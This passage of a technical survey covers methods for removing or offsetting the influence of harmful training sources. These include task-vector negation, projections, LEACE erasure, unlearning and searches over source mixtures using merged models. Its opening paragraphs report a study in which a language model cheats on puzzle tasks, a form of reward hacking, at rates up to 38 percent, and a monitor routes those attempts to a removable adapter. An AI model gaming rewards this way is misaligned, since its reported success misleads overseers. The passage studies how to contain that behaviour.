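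GRAFT adds two adapters to a frozen model, one of which can be removed. Attempts that a monitor flags as cheating update only the removable adapter, and all other attempts update both. The model also trains with the removable adapter off, on a separate coding task that doesn't allow cheating. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the kind of cheating the monitor flags reached up to 38 percent of attempts with both adapters on. With the removable adapter off, cheating of all kinds fell to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training when tested on a version of the task where cheating was impossible.

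In ordinary training on the same rewards, two of three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below the starting model's. GRAFT's better solve rate doesn't show that separating a harmful source protects the target task, because the model solved just as many puzzles when Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters and still switched one off at the end. That model cheated on about 22 percent of attempts, so routing the flagged attempts explains why the cheating disappeared under GRAFT, but not why the model got better at the puzzles.

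## Can a source be removed from a model that was not built for it?

Most models in use have no separate component for each source. An operator can still estimate what a source contributed and subtract it from the finished weights, or filter it out of the representation. At best, the methods below approximate a model trained without the source.

### Subtracting a task vector

The best-known method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract a scaled copy of a source's task vector from the pretrained weights:

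$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. This operation, called negation, takes one subtraction per weight and no gradient step on the edited model. But the operator must first obtain $\tau$ by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the source they want to remove. To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments, and 57 percent of that copy's outputs were toxic. Subtracting the change in weights from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

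The toxic vector had never been added to the model, unlike the vectors that Kuo and colleagues remove. Subtracting it moves the weights away from toxic text, but not necessarily to where training without such text would have left them.

Ilharco and colleagues also tested negation on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They removed eight image tasks, one at a time, and used ImageNet as a control task that the edit should not affect. In the largest model, average accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy equally but left accuracy on the removed task at 60.9, so the direction of the vector matters. Training the model to do badly on the task lowered accuracy on that task to 3.9 percent, but ImageNet accuracy also fell to 16.3.

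The loss on the control task is small partly because the benchmark limits it. According to *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), a model must keep at least 95 percent of its control accuracy, and its score is how far accuracy on the removed task drops while it meets that requirement. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of negation against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination. All these uses aim to remove an unwanted behavior, not to repair a harmed task.

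### When two tasks overlap

Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors of different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, except when the tasks are similar, such as two that involve satellite images and three that involve reading digits. This general pattern may also be why merged models can be used in place of retrained ones to search for the best set of sources to remove.

A model with two weights shows why overlap between tasks matters. Both weights start at zero, and the model's score on a task is the dot product of its weights and that task's vector. Training moves the weights until the score on each task is 1. Task A has the vector (1, 0) and task B has (0.6, 0.8), so both tasks use the first weight. Training on both gives the weights (1, 0.5). Subtracting B's vector leaves (0.4, −0.3), which lowers the score on B to 0 but also lowers the score on A to 0.4, because the subtraction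 removes 0.6 from the first weight, which A still needs.

The table compares this case with two others, in which B is independent of A or pulls against it.

| B's vector | Weights after training on both | Weights after subtracting B's vector | A's score | B's score | B's score if trained on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with A | (1, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
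| (0, 1), independent of A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), opposed to A | (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The edit gives the same weights as training on A alone, (1, 0), only in the independent case. In the overlapping case it also removes too much of B, since a model trained only on A would still score 0.6 on B. An operator whose target task has been harmed hopes for the opposed case, in which subtracting B's vector raises A's score.

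### When negation provably works

The same three cases appear in a theorem by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*. They analyze a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which learns yes-or-no tasks. Each task has its own pattern $\mu$, and the answer depends on whether $\mu$ or its opposite appears more often in the input. The relation between two tasks is $\alpha = \mu_1^\top \mu_2$, which runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. The edited model is

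$$\Psi = \Psi_0 + \Delta_1 + \lambda \Delta_2,$$

where $\Psi_0$ is the pretrained model and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two task vectors. A negative $\lambda$ now means subtraction. Unlearning succeeds if the model has a high error on the second task and a low error on the first. Li and colleagues prove that it does so in these ranges:

- For unrelated tasks ($\alpha = 0$), any $\lambda \le 0$ works, although the bound on the first task's error grows with the size of $\lambda$.
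- For contradictory tasks ($\alpha < 0$), $\lambda$ must be negative, but no further below zero than a limit proportional to $1/\alpha^2$.
- For aligned tasks ($0 < \alpha < 1 - c$, for some constant $c$), the range is $0 \le \lambda \le c/2$. It contains no negative values, so the theorem gives no guarantee for subtraction.

The starting model in this theorem has learned only the first task, so for unrelated tasks, $\lambda = 0$ counts as successful unlearning even though nothing was subtracted. The theorem is more informative about when subtraction is safe for the first task than about whether it can remove something the model has learned.

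Li and colleagues tested the three cases on colored digits, where the model had to tell odd from even and color gave a clue. With unrelated tasks, the best subtraction cut accuracy on the second task to chance, 50 percent, and kept accuracy on the first at 95 percent. With aligned tasks, the best choice was to subtract nothing. With contradictory tasks, accuracy on the second fell to 5 percent, but this is weak evidence of forgetting because the color clue pointed the opposite way in the two tasks. A model that used only color would get about 95 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second without any edit.

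Another test on these digits comes closer to repairing a target task, in this case one that resembled the first task and contradicted the second. Adding the first task's vector alone gave 88.1 percent accuracy on the target. Adding 1.2 times that vector and subtracting 0.6 times the second task's vector gave 91.7 percent, close to the 92.2 percent from fine-tuning on the target itself. Some of the gain may come from using a larger multiple of the first vector. The model had also never trained on the second task, so the subtraction did not undo any harm from it.

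Their test on a language model did start from joint training. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. A score for how closely the model reproduced each text fell by 37 percent for that book, 35 percent for the second Harry Potter book and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*. The subtraction therefore affected the second Harry Potter book almost as much as the first, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to remove only the first.

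### Removing a task with another model's help

Ordinary negation needs a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, remove this restriction by recording what fine-tuning does to a model's outputs instead of its weights. They work with CLIP and five similar families of models. For a sample image $x_i$ and a class description $p_j$, they measure how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between the two:

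$$U_{ij} = \langle f_{\text{ft}}(x_i), g(p_j)\rangle - \langle f_{\text{pre}}(x_i), g(p_j)\rangle,$$

where $f$ turns images into vectors and $g$ does the same for text. The table $U$ has the same shape whatever the model's architecture, so a table from one model can guide an edit to another. A least-squares calculation finds the matrix $A$ that best reproduces $U$ in the model to be edited. To remove the task, they change that model's last layer $W$ to $(I - \lambda A)W$. This takes no gradient steps on the edited model, but it does require another model fine-tuned on the task, unlabeled sample images and the names of the classes.

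Across 240 combinations of task, source model and edited model, the edit at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) lowered accuracy on the removed task by 35.2 points. It also lowered accuracy on the controls, by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and by 6.7 on ImageNet. At half strength, the drops were 23.0 points on the removed task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Going from half to full strength therefore lowered accuracy on the removed task less than the first half did, and harmed the controls more. Beyond full strength, accuracy on the removed task and the controls fell at about the same rate, so the edit was no longer selective. When Park and Cho continued to nearly complete removal, the last eight-point drop on the removed task came with a 25-point drop on a control.

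Their method was more selective than ordinary negation when the control was CIFAR-100, but less selective when it was ImageNet. With the task vector and the edit in the same model, their method removed 36.3 points from the target task and lost 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, while ordinary negation removed 30.1 and lost 13.4. On ImageNet, their method lost 4.2 points and ordinary negation lost 1.6. Training a low-rank adapter to produce the same change lost only 1.3 points on each control, but it removed slightly less of the target task than their method did (31.9 points) and needed gradient steps.

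The controls here, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, are broad collections, and neither closely resembles most of the removed tasks. In the *U* tables, the two satellite-image tasks resembled each other more than the same task did across different models, on average. Removing one would probably hurt the other, as with the Harry Potter books, but the controls would not show it.

All these edits started from models that had not been fine-tuned on the removed task, so the experiments measured the loss of an existing capability. In the same study, fine-tuning on traffic signs lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 31 points on average, but Park and Cho did not test whether their edit could repair this harm.

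### Subtracting only part of a vector

In the overlapping example, B's vector (0.6, 0.8) is the sum of (0.6, 0), which lies along A's vector, and (0, 0.8), which A doesn't use. Subtracting only the second part leaves A's score at 1 and lowers B's from 1 to 0.36. Subtracting 0.625 times that part gives exactly the weights from training on A alone, but in a real model the operator would not know that number.

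Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, apply this idea to whole layers. In each layer, a task vector is a matrix $W_i$ whose outputs lie in certain directions. Let $P_i$ be the projection onto those directions, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and discards the rest. Damirchi and colleagues apply the projections for all the available tasks one after another, and call a direction shared if more than 85 percent of it survives. If $P_{\text{shared}}$ projects onto the shared directions, each task vector splits into

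$$W_i^{\text{shared}} = P_{\text{shared}} W_i, \qquad W_i^{\text{unique}} = W_i - W_i^{\text{shared}}.$$

Only close overlaps pass this threshold. For two single directions, the surviving fraction is the square of the cosine between them. In the example this is 0.36, which is too low to pass, so the method would treat all of B's vector as unique and damage A as much as ordinary negation does.

They tested it by removing toxicity from LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. To find the shared part, they compared the toxic vector with the vectors of seven other models fine-tuned on material such as physics texts and instructions.

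| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average on four control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Subtracting only the unique part of a vector removed more toxicity and did less damage. But what counts as shared depends on which other vectors the operator has. Performance on the control tests fell most with only two vectors, and fell less as the collection grew. Subtracting too strongly still reduced performance on these tests.

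An experiment with image classifiers shows that leaving out the unique parts of other sources can help a target task. Damirchi and colleagues took ten datasets and used each in turn as the target. They combined the vectors from the other nine, with weights fitted to the target's training data, and kept both the pretrained model and the vectors frozen. Accuracy averaged 58.3 percent with whole vectors, 55.3 with only their unique parts and 61.5 with only their shared parts. The unique parts probably include quirks of one dataset that lead to errors on others. However, the 3.2-point gain comes from dropping part of every source, so it doesn't show that any one source is harmful.

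For language models, Bagherifard, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *GenKnowSub*, subtract the shared part instead. They trained LoRA adapters on groups of English tasks, and another on a small amount of Wikipedia text to represent general knowledge. They then subtracted the general adapter from each of the others:

$$\mathrm{LoRA}_i^{\text{res}} = \mathrm{LoRA}_i - \mathrm{LoRA}_{\text{general}}.$$

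A router called Arrow chooses and combines the resulting adapters for each token, without further training. The idea is that the base model already has this general knowledge, and repeating it in every adapter makes the adapters harder to tell apart and combine.

The table gives average accuracy for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on tests it had not been trained for. The general adapter was the average of English, French and German versions.

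| Tests | Base model | With task adapters | With general adapter subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (nine tests) | 63.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| German (four tests) | 39.6 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| French (four tests) | 44.1 | 44.0 | 47.1 |

On the French XNLI test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the English-trained adapters lowered accuracy from 50.8 to 44.4 percent, and the subtraction raised it to 52.9. This is stronger evidence of repair than a control whose accuracy stays level, but it doesn't show what caused the harm. The subtraction changes both which adapters the router selects and what they contain, and Bagherifard and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

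The result also depends on what is subtracted. Subtracting the average of the task adapters gave 62.3 on the English tests, worse than the base model. With Phi-2, a weaker model, subtracting the general adapter improved English by 1.1 points but left German and French 0.3 points below their scores without subtraction.

### Erasing the marker of a source

Sometimes a source does harm only because the representation records where each text came from. Suppose a researcher wants to group congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic. A clustering program groups texts whose embeddings lie close together. Bills resemble each other in style, so the program may separate bills from articles instead of health from education.

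Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, correct this with a method called LEACE, which adjusts the embeddings and leaves the encoder frozen. If $X$ is the embedding and $C$ is the label of its source, the method finds the matrix $P$ that solves

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, C) = 0.$$

The constraint makes the average embedding the same for every source, so no linear classifier can tell the sources apart better than by always guessing the most common one. The first part keeps the change as small as possible. The solution is a formula computed from the covariances, with no gradient steps:

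$$P = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XC})(W\Sigma_{XC})^{+}W, \qquad W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the embeddings, $\Sigma_{XC}$ is their covariance with the source labels, and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for matrices that lack one.

Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models on bills, newspaper articles and presidential orders, sorted into 21 topics. Erasing the source improved clustering for every model and every combination of sources. For bills and articles, a measure of agreement with the true topics (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose by 0.10 to 0.16, including a rise from 0.17 to 0.33 in one small model. Some gains for orders and articles were tiny. Erasing language helped even more in a search for the Italian version of a German court summary, where the share of correct first results rose from 18 to 83 percent for one model. Applying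 an eraser fitted on one collection to unrelated benchmarks did no measurable harm.

LEACE improves the target task here without changing any of the encoder's weights, but it erases only the marker of a source, meaning the information that a text is a bill. What the encoder learned from bills in training, such as legal vocabulary, still shapes every embedding, so this differs from switching off a component. LEACE can erase the marker even if the encoder never trained on these bills, and removing everything the encoder learned from bills might still leave it able to recognize one by its style. Erasing the marker can help when texts group by origin, but it won't correct a false fact or a misleading feature that the model learned from a source.

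The method also needs a source label for every text. Even after removal, a nonlinear classifier might still recover the source. If topic and source are correlated, removing the source also distorts the topic. The method did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each.

### Training the source out

The remaining option is gradient-based unlearning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, study its effect on a model with several tasks. They make the model forget selected images, either for all tasks or for only some of them. For example, an operator might remove a person's photographs from an identification task but keep them for recognizing actions. Huang and colleagues don't test removing a whole source.

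They first derive how much a retained example would change under perfect removal. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training on everything and $\theta_r$ the weights after retraining without the forgotten data. For an example with loss $\ell$,

$$\ell(\theta_r) - \ell(\theta^*) \approx \rho\, \nabla \ell(\theta_r)^\top H_r^{-1} \nabla L_f(\theta_r),$$

where $L_f$ is the loss on the forgotten data, $\rho$ is the size of the forgotten set relative to the retained one, and $H_r$ describes the curvature of the retained loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, after the correction for curvature, then the forgotten data was helping and the loss rises without it. If they oppose each other, the loss falls, which is negative transfer being undone. The formula holds only when the forgotten set is small, so it would be a poor guide to removing a large source.

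Huang and colleagues treat such changes as interference to contain. Their models have one LoRA adapter that all the tasks share, and unlearning updates this adapter. They limit the side effects in two ways. Each task may change the adapter only within its own set of directions, which training keeps nearly perpendicular to those of the other tasks. They also remove from the forgetting gradient $g_f$ the part that lies along the retained data's gradient $g_r$:

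$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

If $g_f = (1, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$, for example, the model takes its forgetting step along (0, 1) only.

They scored each method by how far the resulting model was from the desired behavior, which was to match a retrained model on what it should forget and the original model on what it should keep. Their method reduced this distance by 30 percent compared with the best existing method when forgetting images for all tasks, and by 53 percent when forgetting them for some tasks. But some interference remained. After the model forgot a tenth of a set of indoor photographs for all tasks, its score for labeling objects in the retained photographs fell from 0.935 to 0.873, while a retrained model scored 0.940.

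Giving each task its own adapter, which could be deleted to remove that task, would avoid these updates. Huang and colleagues object that the shared network may still hold information about the task, but this applies only if that network was trained along with the adapters or had already learned about the task.

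## How do you find which combination of sources to remove?

If each of $n$ sources can be on or off, there are $2^n$ possible combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 sources and 1,048,576 for 20. When the sources are in switchable components, an operator can test a combination by evaluating the model on the target task, without retraining it. At one minute per evaluation, testing every combination would take 17 hours for 10 sources and two years for 20. With more than a dozen or so sources, an operator can test only some of the combinations, even with a modular model.

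### Five search procedures

Let $v(S)$ be the model's accuracy when the sources in $S$ are switched on. The operator measures it on a validation set, which contains labeled target examples that the model did not train on.

- Exhaustive search. Compute $v(S)$ for every combination and keep the best.
- Leave-one-out. Score the model with everything on, then with each source off in turn. Switch off every source whose removal raised the score.
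- Greedy backward elimination. Start with everything on and try switching off each source. Make the switch that raises the score most, then repeat with the sources that are left. Stop when no switch raises the score.
- Linear surrogate. Score a random sample of combinations and fit the formula $\hat v(S) = \mu + \sum_{k \in S} \beta_k$ to the results. Switch off every source with a negative $\beta_k$.
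- Shapley values. Put the sources in a random order, switch them on one at a time and record how much each one changes the score. Average over many orders and switch off the sources with a negative average.

| Procedure | Combinations to score | With 10 sources | With 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $2^n$ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 11 | 21 |
| Greedy backward elimination | at most $1 + n(n+1)/2$ | 56 | 211 |
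| Linear surrogate | about $8n$ | 80 | 160 |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | at most $100(n-1)+2$ | 902 | 1,902 |

The two procedures that start from the full model and remove one source at a time can miss a large gain. Suppose sources A and B are nearly identical and both harm the target task, while source C helps it.

| Sources on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 74 |
| B and C | 74 |
| A and C | 74 |
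| A and B | 70 |
| C only | 80 |
| A only, or B only | 70 |
| None | 76 |

With leave-one-out, switching off A or B alone changes nothing and switching off C loses four points, so every source stays on. Greedy elimination stops at its first step for the same reason. Both methods miss the six points that the operator would gain by switching off A and B together. The twinned characters in Murata and colleagues' image generator masked each other's effect in the same way.

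The linear surrogate and Shapley values find the pair because they also use combinations in which one copy is already off. Switching A on lowers the score by six points when B is off and has no effect when B is on, so its average effect is −3. B also gets −3 and C gets +4, so both procedures keep only C. These values can still mislead about single switches, since A's value is −3 but switching off A alone gains nothing while B is on. An operator should therefore test the chosen combination directly.

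Greedy elimination also works here if it accepts switches that leave the score unchanged. It then turns off A and gains six points by turning off B. Real scores are noisy, so the operator would also have to accept small drops, which risks losing a source that helps a little. Starting with every source off and adding them one at a time also gives the correct answer, C alone, but that search fails when two sources help only in combination.

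The linear surrogate goes wrong when one source reverses the effect of another. Suppose C adds eight points by itself, and D adds four points when C is off but subtracts two when C is on. D's average effect is +1, so the surrogate keeps both, although C alone would score two points higher.

Li and colleagues introduced the linear surrogate for choosing sources in multi-task learning. They had to train a model for each combination they sampled, so the number of samples mattered. They proved that for $k$ sources, on the order of $k \log^2 k$ combinations are enough to estimate the coefficients. In experiments on 16 target tasks, fewer than $8k$ were enough. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on new combinations averaged 0.8, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On five text-classification datasets whose sources were noisy automatic labeling rules, training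 on the selected rules improved results by an average of 6.4 percent over training on all of them.

A surrogate with an extra term for each pair of sources could represent near copies and reversals. Twenty sources form 190 pairs and 100 sources form 4,950, so the number of combinations needed to fit the surrogate grows with $k^2$, where $k$ is the number of sources. Li and colleagues considered this infeasible for 100 or more sources, but it is much more practical in a modular model.

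### A signed map of which sources help

Siboni and Rostami used a linear surrogate to measure how each of eight kinds of training question affects the others. A language model wrote all the questions based on the same 110 papers on motor control and its disorders, so the kinds differed mainly in what they asked. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen kinds, and left out the target task. The study took 751 runs on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They call the resulting coefficients a transfer map, which has a positive or negative number for every pair of source and target.

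The map is not symmetric. In the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to the training mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. A similarity score between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this asymmetry. When Siboni and Rostami chose sources by text similarity to the target, accuracy on multi-hop questions and methodological critiques was 3 to 10 points lower than when they used the map.

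To choose a mixture, they kept every source with a positive coefficient. Before training the models, they recorded the gain they predicted for each chosen mixture over training on all seven sources. Across eight comparisons, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. The chosen mixture did better in six comparisons, by up to 13.8 points, and its losses in the other two were too small to distinguish from zero. Multi-hop accuracy in the 32-billion-parameter model was 20 percent before fine-tuning, 22 percent after training on all seven sources and 34 percent with the chosen mixture.

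A simpler search might have done almost as well. In every comparison on multi-hop questions or critiques where the map dropped anything, removing one harmful source accounted for at least three quarters of the predicted gain, so testing the removal of one source at a time would probably have found most of it. In all six comparisons on the motor-control papers, training on only the best single source came within 2.4 points of the chosen mixture, and it beat the mixture in three. But these were single runs, and the chosen mixtures did better on the other tasks.

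The additive formula missed some interactions between sources. Adding a term for each pair of sources raised the share of variance that the surrogate explained in unseen mixtures from 0.77 to 0.84 for Qwen3 and from 0.75 to 0.85 for Mistral. On a second, smaller collection of cancer abstracts, the extra terms lowered the share from 0.56 to 0.52, probably because there was too little data to fit them.

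Making and reusing the map can take fairly little compute. With 24 runs, which took about 22 hours of GPU time for the largest model, the search kept 96 percent of the gain from the full set of runs. The mixtures chosen with the largest model also beat training on everything in 11 of 12 comparisons on smaller models. But the map for the cancer abstracts correlated only weakly to moderately with the others, so a new collection of text needs its own map.

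The gain of up to 13.8 points does not measure what an operator would recover by switching off a component. Siboni and Rostami held the total number of examples fixed, so dropping a source gave the others more training. Each source gets 857 examples when there are seven sources and 1,500 when there are four. Switching off a component after training gives the others no extra training. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a source from the effect of its share of the examples. Their scores also come from an automatic comparison with machine-written answers. When they counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

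### Do merged models predict retraining?

If an operator will use the modular model itself, the score with a component off is the score of the model in use, so the operator doesn't need to predict the result of retraining. A prediction is useful to someone who wants to search with little compute and then train a new model on the chosen sources. Most of the evidence on such predictions comes from merged models. The developer trains one copy of a model on each source, then averages the weights of any chosen set of copies. The average stands in for a model trained on those sources together and requires no further training.

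Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) introduced this use of merging in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*. They pretrained a 130-million-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of general text, then trained separate copies on different parts of Wikipedia or of a collection of academic papers, one billion tokens each. For random pairs and triples of parts, they averaged the copies' weights and compared the result with a single model trained on those parts together. On text from outside the training collections, the two models' perplexities correlated at between 0.95 and 0.99.

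Evaluating every pair of the 128 parts of the academic collection by ordinary training would have taken about 81,000 GPU-hours, while training one copy per part takes about 640. The small merged models also predicted the results of ordinary training for 1.1-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.93.

The copies need equal amounts of training. Na and colleagues also mixed whole fields of study, some much larger than others. The correlation was 0.79 when they averaged one copy per field, each trained in proportion to the field's size, and 0.98 when they built each field's model from copies trained on one billion tokens each. They compared only mixtures with the same number of parts, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding what to remove, because removing a source always changes that number.

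In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of datasets drawn from a pool of six or seven. The image experiments used eight classification tasks, with each task in turn as the target and the other seven as sources. The language experiments fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on combinations of six datasets, mainly to improve its Japanese. For each combination, the researchers both averaged the separately trained models and fine-tuned a new model on all the chosen data. The correlation between the two models' accuracies, averaged over the targets, was 0.78 for images and 0.57 for language. Measures of similarity between the datasets and the target were much weaker predictors, with correlations no stronger than 0.3.

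Tao and colleagues then used the merged models to choose a combination for each target and fine-tuned on it. The table gives average test scores.

| Training data | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A random combination | 0.417 | 0.395 |
| All datasets | 0.482 | 0.403 |
| Combination chosen with merged models | 0.524 | 0.489 |
| Combination chosen by fine-tuning on every one | 0.568 | 0.512 |

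Using merged models to choose the combination gave about half of the available gain over using all the data on image tasks and almost four fifths on language tasks, even though their correlation with fine-tuning was weaker for language. The chosen combination was sometimes poor. For translation, it scored 0.176, compared with 0.197 for all the datasets.

The search also excluded the option of using no source. For four of the eight image targets, fine-tuning on any combination made the model worse than the pretrained one, so the best choice was to remove every source. An operator should always include the empty combination in a search. For images, the chosen merged models averaged 0.587, better than any of the fine-tuned results in the table, so retraining on the chosen sources would have lowered the average score.

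Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why merging can imitate joint training. Suppose source $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of its loss at the starting weights and $H_i$ the curvature of that loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If $s$ is the number of training steps times the step size, joint training changes the weights by approximately

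$$-s \sum_i p_i g_i + \frac{s^2}{2} \sum_i \sum_j p_i p_j H_i g_j,$$

while averaging separately trained models with the same shares changes them by

$$-s \sum_i p_i g_i + \frac{s^2}{2} \sum_i p_i H_i g_i.$$

The two formulas differ only in the last term. In joint training, learning from source $j$ changes the gradient of source $i$, and merging leaves this interaction out. The difference grows with the square of $s$, so merging should match joint training most closely when the separate models have moved only a short way from their common starting point. The merged and jointly trained models can perform differently even when their weights are close.

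Wang and colleagues searched for the best proportions of mathematics, code, instruction data and web text for a late stage of pretraining. They trained four copies of a model with 8 billion parameters on about 5 billion tokens each, merged them, and checked the merged models' ranking against 12 full training runs. The rank correlation was 0.92 for the overall score and ranged from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge. They estimate that the search used 20 billion training tokens, compared with 2 trillion for ten full trials. The mixture it found averaged 58.4 on their benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for proportions their data team had tuned by hand and 54.2 for sampling each domain in proportion to its size.

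Merged models can rule out bad mixtures more reliably than they can pick the best of the good ones, so a high overall correlation can overstate how useful they are in a search. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 reference models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of seven datasets, using 50 billion tokens each. The rank correlation with merged models was 0.81 over all 96, but only 0.59 among the best quarter. For general language benchmarks, it was zero among the best quarter.

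For these results, each copy trained on half general text and half text from its own source. Without general text, the overall correlation, averaged over three training lengths, fell from 0.79 to 0.65. General text probably keeps the copies similar enough to average well, but it also means no copy represents its source alone.

Training the copies for longer can make them worse for merging. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on eight image tasks and seven language tasks for 2 to 2,048 steps, and merged them at each stage. For most merging methods, the merged model was best after 256 to 512 steps. By 2,048 steps it had lost about 1 to 3 points on images and 2.4 to 4.6 on language, although the separate language models had improved from 78.2 to 81.9 percent on their own tasks. The losses were larger for LoRA adapters. Horoi and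 colleagues' explanation is that late in training the models mostly memorize a few difficult examples, and the resulting changes interfere with each other in the merged model.

Unlike the other methods, plain averaging did not get worse with longer training, though its accuracy was lower overall. The stand-in studies all use plain or weighted averages, so this finding does not directly undermine their correlations. The risk is greater for an operator who adds together adapters from different places. A source could look harmful because someone trained its adapter for too long, even though the same data might do no harm in a joint training run.

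### The best of many scores is partly luck

A search tends to pick a combination that was lucky on the validation set. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent, its score on 500 examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. Now suppose all 1,024 combinations of 10 sources are equally good, so that there is nothing to gain from removing anything. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.2 standard errors above the true accuracy on average. The search would report 86 percent for a model that is really 80 percent accurate, and the operator would see a gain of six points that does not exist.

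In practice, the errors are correlated, because every combination answers the same 500 questions and most combinations give similar answers. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected advantage from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, which reduces it to about 1.8 points. That is still as large as many of the real gains in the research above. Searching fewer combinations also reduces this advantage, and leave-one-out compares only 11 scores for 10 sources. A linear surrogate helps too, because each of its coefficients averages over many scores, which cancels some of the noise.

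The remedy is to compare the chosen combination with the model that has every source switched on, once, using fresh examples that were not used in the search. If the two models disagree on a tenth of 500 fresh examples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a true gain of six points would be clear but a gain of one point would not. If the operator searches again after seeing this result, the fresh examples become part of the search and can no longer serve as a test.

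Tao and colleagues chose combinations on validation data and reported scores on separate test data. Their results show that these choices can be noisy. For entity extraction, fine-tuning on every combination and keeping the one with the best validation score gave a test score of 0.078, while the combination chosen with merged models scored 0.096. As a different safeguard, Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before they trained the test models.

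Testing more combinations can lead to a worse choice. When Li and colleagues increased the number of merged models in their search from 224 to 448, the average rank of the resulting mixture among their 96 reference models worsened from 24.0 to 27.7. They suggest that the larger search may have fitted noise. This is weak evidence, because the average rank improved from 29.0 to 27.7 when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same two mixtures.

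More data from the sources does not solve the problem if examples of the target task are scarce. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study this in a simpler setting, where the goal is to estimate $d$ numbers that describe the target. The target has $n_0$ samples and each source has $n$, but the numbers that describe a source may differ from the target's. Someone who knew a limit on each source's bias could decide which sources to pool. If a set $S$ including the target has $N_S$ samples in total and its most biased source is off by at most $h_S$, the best achievable squared error is of the order of

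$$\min_S \left( \frac{d\tau^2}{N_S} + h_S^2 \right),$$

where $\tau$ measures the noise in the data. Adding a source reduces the first term but may increase the second.

Chakraborty and Maity ask how much worse the error must be for someone who does not know the biases. With one source, there is essentially no extra cost. With a fixed number of sources greater than one, the worst-case error grows by a factor of the order of

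$$\max\left(1, \frac{n}{d\,n_0}\right).$$

For example, with $d = 50$ and 200 target samples, not knowing the biases does not substantially increase the error when each source has up to about 10,000 samples. With a million samples per source, it can make the error roughly 100 times as large.

The proof uses two situations that look almost the same. Suppose one source points to the value 1 and another to the value 3. If the true target value is 0, the first source is closer, but if it is 4, the second one is. The sources' data are identical in both cases, so only the target's own samples can be used to tell which source to trust. More source data therefore doesn't help identify the right source, though it does increase the benefit of choosing it.

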